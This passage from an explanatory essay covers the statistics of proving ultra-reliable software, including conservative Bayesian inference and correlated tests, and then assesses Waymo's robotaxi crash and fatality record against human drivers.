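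A billion hours is about 114,000 years. To find out what a shorter test can show, Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. They describe the observer's prior with two numbers, *a* and *c*, which work like an earlier record of *a* failures in *c* hours. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is ((*c* + *t*)/(*c* + *t* + *s*))^*a*. For an observer with almost no prior opinion, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, so the chance is *t*/(*t* + *s*). This is one half when *s* equals *t*, so a clean run gives only an even chance of another as long, as with Laplace's rule.

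After 1,000 failure-free hours, this observer should expect about a 1% chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and a one-in-a-million chance that the program will last another billion hours. A stronger prior gives a more favorable answer, but that answer comes almost entirely from the prior. If a is 1, c must be 999,000 for the observer to finish a 1,000-hour test believing that the program has an even chance of lasting another million hours. The observer must therefore have believed before the test that the program had an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours.

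At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system being tested, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

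Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then limit what anyone can claim. One is whether the test oracle, the program or person that checks each answer, catches every wrong one.

Even airline service has not produced enough evidence to show that flight-control software meets its reliability target. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, report that the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours, with apparently no critical failure of their flight-control systems. That is about 150 million hours. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure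 rate of one in 50 million hours, 20 times the target. Gathering this evidence also took 25 years of passenger service.

### Repairs, spare versions and past projects

Developers might hope to extrapolate from a program's improvement as they remove faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending this trend to the level needed for flight control, they found that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

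Progress slows because the most frequently triggered faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If just one such fault had a catastrophic effect, its failure rate would be about 23 times the aviation target.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system then fails about once in 90 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour.

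Testing cannot establish independence at these levels either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, about 300 times as often as independence would imply. In a century of testing, each version would fail about nine times, but there is a 92% chance that no two would fail together. The testers could easily conclude that the versions were independent, and so judge the system to be about 300 times safer than it is.

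Experiments with less reliable programs give good reason to doubt that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so teams working separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

A good record on earlier projects also adds less confidence than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to development methods. If a method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all ten of its projects, the rule gives it a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the eleventh. Few developers can prove even one such success. Littlewood and Wright (1996) modelled this kind of learning more fully in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* and found that even an excellent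 record from similar products, or from the same product in other settings, raises confidence only modestly.

### Finding the least favourable prior

A clean test record cannot settle how likely the software is to fail, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and engineers can rarely justify a complete one. They may be able to defend a single statement, for example that they are 75% sure, after studying the design, that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 100,000. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a few statements like this and assumes as little else as possible. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea.

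A reactor protection system acts only when something else goes wrong. Each such occasion is called a "demand", and the system's failure probability is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the target was 1 in 1,000 for the main protection system, which relies on software, and 1 in 10,000 for a hard-wired backup.

Suppose an assessor needs to show that a system's failure probability is at most b = 1 in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor is θ = 75% sure that it is at most ε = 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief. In principle, the method updates each of them on n failure-free tests using Bayes' rule, then reports the lowest resulting probability that the system meets the requirement.

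In practice it is possible to work out where the least favourable prior must put its weight. The 75% goes at exactly 1 in 100,000, because that is the value in its range least likely to produce a clean record. The other 25% goes just above 1 in 10,000. Any lower and the system would meet the requirement. Any higher and the clean record would count more heavily against it. The assessor's guaranteed confidence after n clean tests is therefore

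θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

This prior gives 88% confidence after 10,000 failure-free tests and 99.1% after 40,000, and the confidence approaches certainty as failure-free tests continue. Every other prior consistent with the assessor's statement gives at least as much confidence.

The guaranteed figure will be too high if the assessor was not justified in being 75% sure. It will also be too high if the tests are not independent, because the formula assumes independence when it multiplies the chances of passing each one.

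### When failures cluster

Control software reads a stream of measurements such as pressure, temperature or airspeed, and each reading is usually close to the last. The inputs therefore trace a trajectory through the space of possible inputs. A fault makes the program fail on every input in some part of that space, called a failure region. The trajectory may stay outside this region for a very long time, then enter it and stay there for a while.

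Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, built this possibility into conservative Bayesian inference. They give other reasons to expect failures to cluster. One failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely, or an aircraft may fly into bad weather that puts increasing stress on its control system.

Their model, which the statistician Klotz published in 1973, has two parameters. The failure probability x is the chance that an execution picked at random fails. The other parameter, λ, is the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another failure. Together they determine q, the chance that a success is followed by a failure. For the overall failure probability to stay at x from one execution to the next, x must equal xλ + (1 − x)q, so q = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The first execution succeeds with probability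 1 − x, and each later one, following a success, succeeds with probability 1 − q. The probability of n successes in a row is therefore

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the probability that the next execution fails, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is greater than x, failures and successes both cluster. If λ is 1, then q is zero and the probability of n successes is 1 − x, however large n is. The program stays either inside or outside its failure region, so it fails every test or passes every test, and tests after the first add no information. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, point out that a program with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 could then have almost a 99.99% chance of passing every test.

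Less extreme clustering also matters. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 1,000 demands in the long run, ten times the limit in the example. If its failures are independent, it has a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If λ is instead 0.999, so that each burst of failures lasts 1,000 executions on average, the same long-run failure rate gives it a 98.9% chance of passing them all.

More ordinary problems can have the same effect. The software that generates the tests may never produce an input from the failure region, or the oracle may miss wrong answers. These are faults in the testing rather than links between successive executions, but they also let an unreliable program pass any number of tests, and repeating the tests will not expose them.

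### How confidence rises and then falls

To allow for these possibilities, the assessor states one more belief, the probability φ that test outcomes are positively correlated, meaning that λ is greater than x. The least favourable prior gives this probability to a program that just misses the requirement and has λ equal to 1. The assessor's guaranteed confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

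Salako and Zhao also allow for negative correlation, in which one failure makes another less likely. This has almost no effect when the record is failure-free, and the formula above omits it.

In the first example, the assessor is again 75% confident that the probability of failure is no more than 1 in 100,000, and the required bound is again 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, guaranteed confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The table shows the formula's results for two values of φ. In the last column, ε is zero, which means the assessor is 75% sure that the software has no faults.

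| Clean tests | Certainly independent | φ = 1% | φ = 5% | φ = 5%, software may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 84.6% | 85.9% |
| 40,000 | 99.1% | 97.2% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 78.9% | 42.8% | 93.8% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 93.8% |

With φ at 5%, the assessor's confidence rises from 75% before testing to a peak of 90.4% after about 36,000 tests. It falls back to 75% by about 161,000 tests and then drops below that starting level.

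The fall occurs because a long enough clean record counts against the good program too. Early on, the record mainly counts against programs that fail independently on 1 in 10,000 demands. But even software that fails only once in 100,000 demands is unlikely to get through a million of them without failing. A program with λ equal to 1 is as likely to pass a million tests as it is to pass one, so it becomes the best remaining explanation for such a long clean run.

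A very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the system has passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor instead gives a prior probability of less than half a percent to the tests being positively correlated, that bound rises to 1 in 10.

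These results give the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs, and a sensible assessor's own confidence need not fall so soon. The least favourable prior puts the whole 75% at a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000, but someone who thinks the probability might well be 1 in a billion would not be surprised by a million clean tests. Still, a fuller prior only postpones the problem. In their paper on the unnecessity of assuming independence, Salako and Zhao let the assessor use any continuous prior for the failure probability, and prove that guaranteed confidence still eventually falls to zero if φ is above zero. Guaranteed confidence stays close to the result of the independent calculation at first, and does so for longer when the assessor starts out more confident.

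The model is limited because it assumes that λ never changes and that only the latest outcome affects the next. In the earlier two-regime example, the harsh regime causes failures on only 10% of steps and λ is also about 10%, so the model would badly underestimate the chance of a long clean run. Salako and Zhao suggest extending the model to longer memories, and treat this version as the simplest way to check whether a claim depends on assuming independence.

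### What a failure can add

If λ is 1, a program either always fails or never does. A single failure with successes on either side rules this out. Weaker clustering is still possible, but it cannot explain an unlimited run of successes. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 10,000 executions, in bursts that last 100 executions on average, so λ is 0.99. Its chance of running without a failure is 37% over the next million executions, but only 0.005% over the next ten million.

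A long clean run after an isolated failure can exclude explanations that a perfect record never could, and guaranteed confidence can then approach certainty. Salako and Zhao show this with an example about self-driving cars, where no one expects the software to be free of faults and a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a record with none.

Reaching the required confidence takes a great deal of further testing. Each extra failure adds substantially to the number of failure-free tests required, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones. If the assessor began with at least as much belief in positive correlation as in the reliability goal, a few isolated failures reduce guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Testers can get part of the benefit with less effort by planting a known fault and checking that their tests detect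 it. This would expose a broken oracle but would not show whether the tests reach the regions where unknown faults lie.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) extends the method and quantifies the effect of failures. It calculates the lowest justifiable probability that software will handle its next m demands, given its past successes and failures. The assessor can state probabilities for any number of ranges of the failure probability. The paper gives a general solution, whereas earlier work solved special cases one at a time.

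In one comparison, the assessor wants to be about 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the assessor must first see 4,602 demands without a failure. A conservative assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges for the chance of failure per demand: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

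The uniform prior puts most of its weight on high failure probabilities, which a few thousand successes easily rule out. The least favourable prior puts the same weight on a failure probability of about 1 in 4,200. Software with a higher failure probability would be less likely to have passed the tests, and software with a lower one would be less likely to fail in the next 46 demands.

After one failure, the requirement rises to 9,229 demands with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the conservative one. An assessor who had stated probabilities for only two ranges could never regain confidence after a failure, because the least favourable prior could put the failure probability close to 1. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing,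 rather than start a new count. All these figures assume independent demands, so the extension does not yet deal with clustering.

### Software that may be perfect

The last column of the table never falls, because a program without faults can pass any number of tests. Software is "perfect" here if it will never fail in its intended setting, however long it runs. If θ is the assessor's prior probability that it is perfect, guaranteed confidence rises towards a ceiling of θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ).

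In Salako and Zhao's reactor example, the assessor starts out 70% sure that the protection software has no faults. The ceiling on that confidence is 98.6% if φ is 1% and 93.3% if φ is 5%. If φ is 30%, the ceiling is 70%, so testing cannot raise the assessor's confidence. The assessor can reach 99% only by putting φ below about 0.7% before testing begins. After enough tests without a failure, the only remaining explanations are that the software is perfect or that its failures are perfectly correlated, and further successes do not help the assessor distinguish between them.

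Littlewood and Rushby have argued, as Zhao and colleagues explain, that perfection can be more believable than a failure rate of one in a billion. A very low but non-zero rate implies that the software has faults that almost never cause a failure, which is hard to establish for a complicated program. Perfection needs only a program simple enough for its designers to have got everything right, and analysis of the design can provide evidence of that. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded in 2011 that careful development is evidence of perfection but provides little evidence for any particular failure rate.

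Considering the probability that a system is perfect also makes it easier to reason about its whole lifetime. To be 99% sure that a system will survive 100 demands, an assessor needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand. For 10,000 demands, it must be about 1 in a million. But an assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect is at least 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

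Littlewood and Rushby's main result concerns a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down the plant. Channel A is a complicated program that probably has faults, while channel B is much simpler and may be perfect. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be wrong, because a demand that defeats one may well be hard for the other. At Sizewell B, the targets of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 multiply to 1 in 10 million, the figure required of the whole protection system, but multiplying them is valid only if the channels fail independently.

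Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply A's failure probability by the probability that B is imperfect. B either contains a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives, so once both probabilities are known, A's failure on a random demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect. They then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the product is an upper limit on the chance that both channels fail. If A fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in a million.

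Assessors do not know either probability exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Zhao and colleagues report that later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo removes the need to describe that link but gives a more conservative result.

The argument is sound, but it requires great confidence that channel B is perfect. The protection system for the British version of the European Pressurised Reactor must have a failure probability of no more than 1 in a billion per demand. Under British guidance from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. If channel A just achieves 1 in 10,000, the assessor must be 99.999% sure that B is perfect to meet the reactor's requirement.

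Mathematical proof is the most obvious source of such confidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof concerns a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out something about the real plant. They thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but could not yet name an example. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, an assessor has little basis for choosing between 99% and 99.999% confidence in a proof.

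Failure-free tests can't supply the missing confidence either. Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to the probability that software is perfect, and found the most cautious answer too pessimistic to be useful. The least favourable prior can include software that is imperfect but fails less than once in a trillion demands, unless the assessor rules this out. No practical test can distinguish such software from perfect software. They therefore recommend that, before seeing the test results, assessors examine the priors their stated beliefs allow and reject any they find unbelievable.

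### Doubt about the safety case

Aviation certifiers have mostly avoided these calculations. The industry's software guidelines state that methods for estimating the probability of software errors cannot be trusted enough for certification, and prescribe careful design and checking instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this keeps the required failure rate without showing that the software meets it. The A320's long service suggests that the prescribed practices can produce very reliable software, but it does not show how often they fail to do so.

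Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much doubt about a safety argument matters when a system is new. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the argument is right and the failure probability is at most 1 in a billion per flight. If the argument is wrong, the assessor trusts only that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The upper bound on the risk of the next flight is then 0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3, or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a trillion would barely change the bound, but cutting the doubt to 0.1% would reduce it tenfold.

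Such doubt is reasonable because safety claims are sometimes wrong. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

Accident-free service reduces the bound only gradually. If the assessor begins 80% sure that the failure probability is 1 in 100,000 or lower, it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands to reduce the bound on the probability of failure on the next demand to 1 in 10,000. One proposed response is to introduce new systems in small numbers and investigate every near miss, so that operators learn about a mistaken safety claim while few people are exposed to it.

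## Self-driving cars and fatal crashes

Robotaxis entered service in roughly this way, a few at a time. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. It drove 20.9 million there in 2024, by which time it also operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The standard for self-driving cars is also much easier to test than the one for airliners. People mostly want to know whether the cars kill less often than human drivers do. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, whereas the target for an aircraft system is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

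### The 275-million-mile test

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, if the cars drive n miles without a death, the upper bound on their death rate is about 3/n per mile. They would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring that bound down to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

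In 2016 it was impractical to drive that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had a fleet of 55 cars that had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

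A good car could also easily fail the test. A car five times as safe as a human driver would still have a 45% chance of being involved in at least one death within 275 million miles. After a death, the tester can no longer rely on a clean record and has to estimate the death rate, which takes many more miles. If the car's rate is close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A tester would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, and 215 billion miles if it is 5% safer.

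These calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk and that neither the car nor the roads change. They also ignore everything engineers know about the car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. But it defends the simpler calculation as a check, because many safety claims rest on too little evidence even under the assumption that nothing changes.

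### The record by 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Earlier in the year it reported driving more than four million miles a week, and at that rate its total was probably about 360 million by early December. Waymo was the only company that Teoh and colleagues could compare with human drivers, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

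This record includes deaths. Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks robotaxi incidents for lawyers and others, dates the first fatal collision involving a car with no human driver to January 2025, when a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a crash in San Francisco. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. A second vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025). In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). There may have been other deaths.

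The human rate of 1.09 includes people who died through no fault of the driver whose miles are being counted. Leaving out deaths that other drivers caused might give Waymo a record without a counted death almost exactly as long as Kalra and Paddock required, but its count would then be narrower than the human one.

Teoh and colleagues provide data for a fairer comparison. In the cities and years they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, excluding motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every driver in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo had at least two. If it had only two, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of doing at least as well, rising to 15% if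 Waymo had three. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test for a difference in deaths alone.

### Counting injuries instead

Less severe crashes are much more common, so their rates can be estimated after fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate of reported injuries. That is about a seventieth of the distance needed to show the same for deaths.

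Waymo's own researchers have published several comparisons of this kind in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles and, according to Teoh and colleagues, found 55% fewer crashes. A later study by the same group covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. It also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported.

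The table shows what Waymo's latest percentages imply for all 271 million miles. The last row uses the rate from Teoh and colleagues' data and the two deaths up to June 2026. The ranges do not include uncertainty in the human rates.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 77% to 85% fewer |
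| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Death | about 6 | at least 2 | 96% fewer to 20% more |

The main weakness of these comparisons is that people and companies report crashes differently. Waymo had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this, but it doesn't adjust the human rates of airbag deployments or serious injuries. Its advantage on those two measures is therefore probably larger than it looks.

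Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method. They read reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million miles through the end of 2024, they counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos, 68% fewer than for human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% rarer, partly because almost half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo points out that its reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is about as large as its reduction in crashes with injuries.

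Insurance claims show why a short record with no failures needs careful interpretation, even for events less serious than fatal crashes. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles. Their next study, over 25 million miles, found some injury claims, but 92% fewer than for human drivers, which is still an excellent result.

### From injuries to deaths

The rate of fatal crashes equals the rate of injury crashes multiplied by the share of injury crashes that kill someone. The injury crash rate of robotaxis therefore predicts their fatal crash rate only if that share is about the same for robotaxis as for human drivers, or if the difference is known.

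There are good reasons to expect the share of crashes that are fatal to differ between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Drinking, speeding and phone use cause many of the worst human crashes, and Waymo's software avoids all three, so its share could be lower. But the software cannot remove other people's mistakes. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles hit Waymos from behind only 40% less often, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious errors by other drivers.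 If most of the remaining crashes are caused by other people's reckless driving, a larger share of them may be deadly.

The deaths so far fit this pattern but are too few to establish it. Two deaths among 183 injury crashes is about twice the proportion for human drivers. Waymo's figures imply one crash causing serious injury or death around Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The deaths in Tempe and San Francisco probably occurred in two of these three crashes. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten such crashes is fatal.

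Even so, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, so they would kill as often as human drivers only if their injury crashes were 5.6 times as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. If they were twice as likely to be fatal, there would still be about two thirds fewer deaths. This is a reasonable argument that Waymo's cars already save lives on the roads where they drive, even though the count of deaths cannot yet prove it.

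Waymo also has evidence that does not depend on its mileage. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested the company's software in simulations of them. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful because the simulations cover fatal situations directly, but it relies on the company's simulator and on crashes that human drivers caused.

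Injury rates can't be used to predict deaths from a danger that causes no lesser crashes first. Kalra and Paddock give the example of a cyberattack. An attacker who took control of a whole fleet could kill many people in an hour, even after years of low injury rates.

### New software, cities and seasons

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since driverless service began. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions about each one, and that researchers have long pooled data in this way to study other safety features, such as automatic braking. Humanoid Liability puts the total at 96 million miles in June 2025, so about 65% of the miles up to June 2026 came from the final 12 months, which gives recent versions more weight.

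Pooling would still hide a fault in the newest version for a while. Suppose Waymo installs new software on all its cars and drives 17 million miles with it in a month. The cars would have about 12 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and about 65 at the human rate, so a serious general decline in safety would show up in the injury figures within weeks. Fatal crashes would not reveal it, because the expected number is 0.4 even at the human rate. A fault that matters only in a rare situation might not show up in the injury or fatality figures.

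An error in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, whereas a bad human driver endangers the people near one car. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Humanoid Liability also lists more than 20 violations involving school buses that the Austin school district documented in 2025. Injury statistics miss warning signs like these if nobody gets hurt. However, once a company understands a fault, it can correct every car, which nobody can do with human drivers.

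The results have held up well in new cities so far. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers' rate, but that figure was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Across Waymo's five main cities, human drivers have between 1.95 and 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo has between 0.52 and 0.86. Waymo reported nearly the same overall reductions after 220 million miles as after 271 million. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not yet driven.

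All five cities have little snow, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Suppose a car is five times as safe as a human driver in familiar conditions, and 5% of its future miles will be in unfamiliar ones. It would lose its whole advantage only if it were about 16 times as dangerous as a human driver in the unfamiliar conditions. That may be unlikely for an ordinary change of city, but miles driven in familiar conditions cannot rule it out.

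Waymo uses more than its past mileage to approve new software. Before each release, it compares the results of several kinds of test with set criteria and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It then uses crash statistics to check whether that process worked. This order is sensible because the statistics for a new version arrive only after the public has started riding in it. Each successful release is evidence for the approval process as well as for that version, but it is weaker evidence about the next release if the next change is unlike the earlier ones.

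### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which General Motors owned. Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and the collision led to the end of its programme.

Ordinary driving gives almost no evidence about how a self-driving car will behave when a person is trapped underneath it. After most minor collisions, a car should move out of the way of traffic, but in this case it must stay where it is. A car that has never had a collision has never had to tell these cases apart, so a million miles without one don't show whether it can.

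Cruise's less serious crashes would not have settled the question either. Between 2021 and 2024, its driverless cars had 41 crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported to the police. Of these, 29 caused no injury, and only two involved a pedestrian. Developers can instead stage the situation with a dummy or simulate it, but only if someone thinks of it first.

A large enough fleet encounters such situations routinely. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 55 injury crashes that followed from an earlier collision over the 271 million miles its cars drove, or about one every five million miles. Waymo's cars had 23, a smaller reduction than for most other types of crash. The fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026 began like the Cruise collision, when another car threw a person against a driverless one.

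### Predicting what other drivers will do

Self-driving cars often learn to predict the movements of nearby vehicles from recordings of human drivers. Some planning methods then guarantee safety with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that another vehicle leaves the area in which the software expects it to stay. Cheng, Murray and Burdick, in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found that published work of this kind used values of δ no lower than 0.001. If δ is 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, the guarantee fails about once every three hours. They argue that δ has to be below 1 in 100 million.

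To see whether learned models could reach that level, they used highD, a dataset of traffic recorded on German motorways. They cut the recordings into ten-second trajectories and split these into training and test sets. For each test vehicle, they found training vehicles that had moved in nearly the same way for the first two seconds, with similar traffic around them. They fitted a model to what those vehicles did next, then checked how often the test vehicles went outside the model's limits.

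They made the task unrealistically easy. The models knew which lane each vehicle was heading for, and were tested only on situations like those in the training data. They had to predict only two seconds ahead, because a real car keeps revising its plan. The most common type of model, which assumes that deviations follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, was reasonably accurate for events with a probability of 1% or more. For rarer events, the models were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four bell curves did not help.

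More data cannot correct a model that assumes the wrong shape of distribution, as an invented example shows. Suppose 999 drivers in 1,000 stay close to their expected path, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and one in 1,000 wanders, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. A single bell curve fitted to unlimited data from these drivers has a standard deviation of 0.304 metres. Under that curve, the chance of a deviation of more than 1.8 metres is about 1 in 330 million. The true chance is about 1 in 4,300, roughly 76,000 times higher. The curve fits nearly every driver very well, and engineers who collect more data only become more confident in it.

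Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which looks for limits that contain a given share of the trajectories and makes no assumption about the shape. More data did help here, but limits for events ten times rarer needed ten times as many recordings. Extending this trend to 1 in 100 million, they estimated that a developer would need trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and lorries in the United States drove about five trillion in 2018. A theorem about learning from examples gives a lower bound on the data needed that grows in much the same way, so they doubt that a better method of the same kind could avoid the problem.

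A prediction error need not cause a crash, because the other vehicle may swerve into an empty lane and the car can brake. These results therefore do not mean that self-driving cars are thousands of times more dangerous than their makers believe. Waymo's crash record is direct evidence that a car can drive well without exact probabilities for rare manoeuvres. But the study undermines any claim that a car is safe to 1 in 100 million if that figure comes from a learned model.

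Combining sensors can make such figures easier to reach. If a laser scanner and a camera each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will miss it together once in 100 million times. Cheng and colleagues think independence may be a fair assumption for sensors but not for two predictions of the same driver's behaviour. They suggest adding rules that drivers can be relied on to obey, for example that nobody pretends to let another car merge and then speeds up to hit it. Such rules would make extreme behaviour easier to plan for, but the guarantee would hold only while other drivers obeyed them.

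## Mortgage securities rated before 2007

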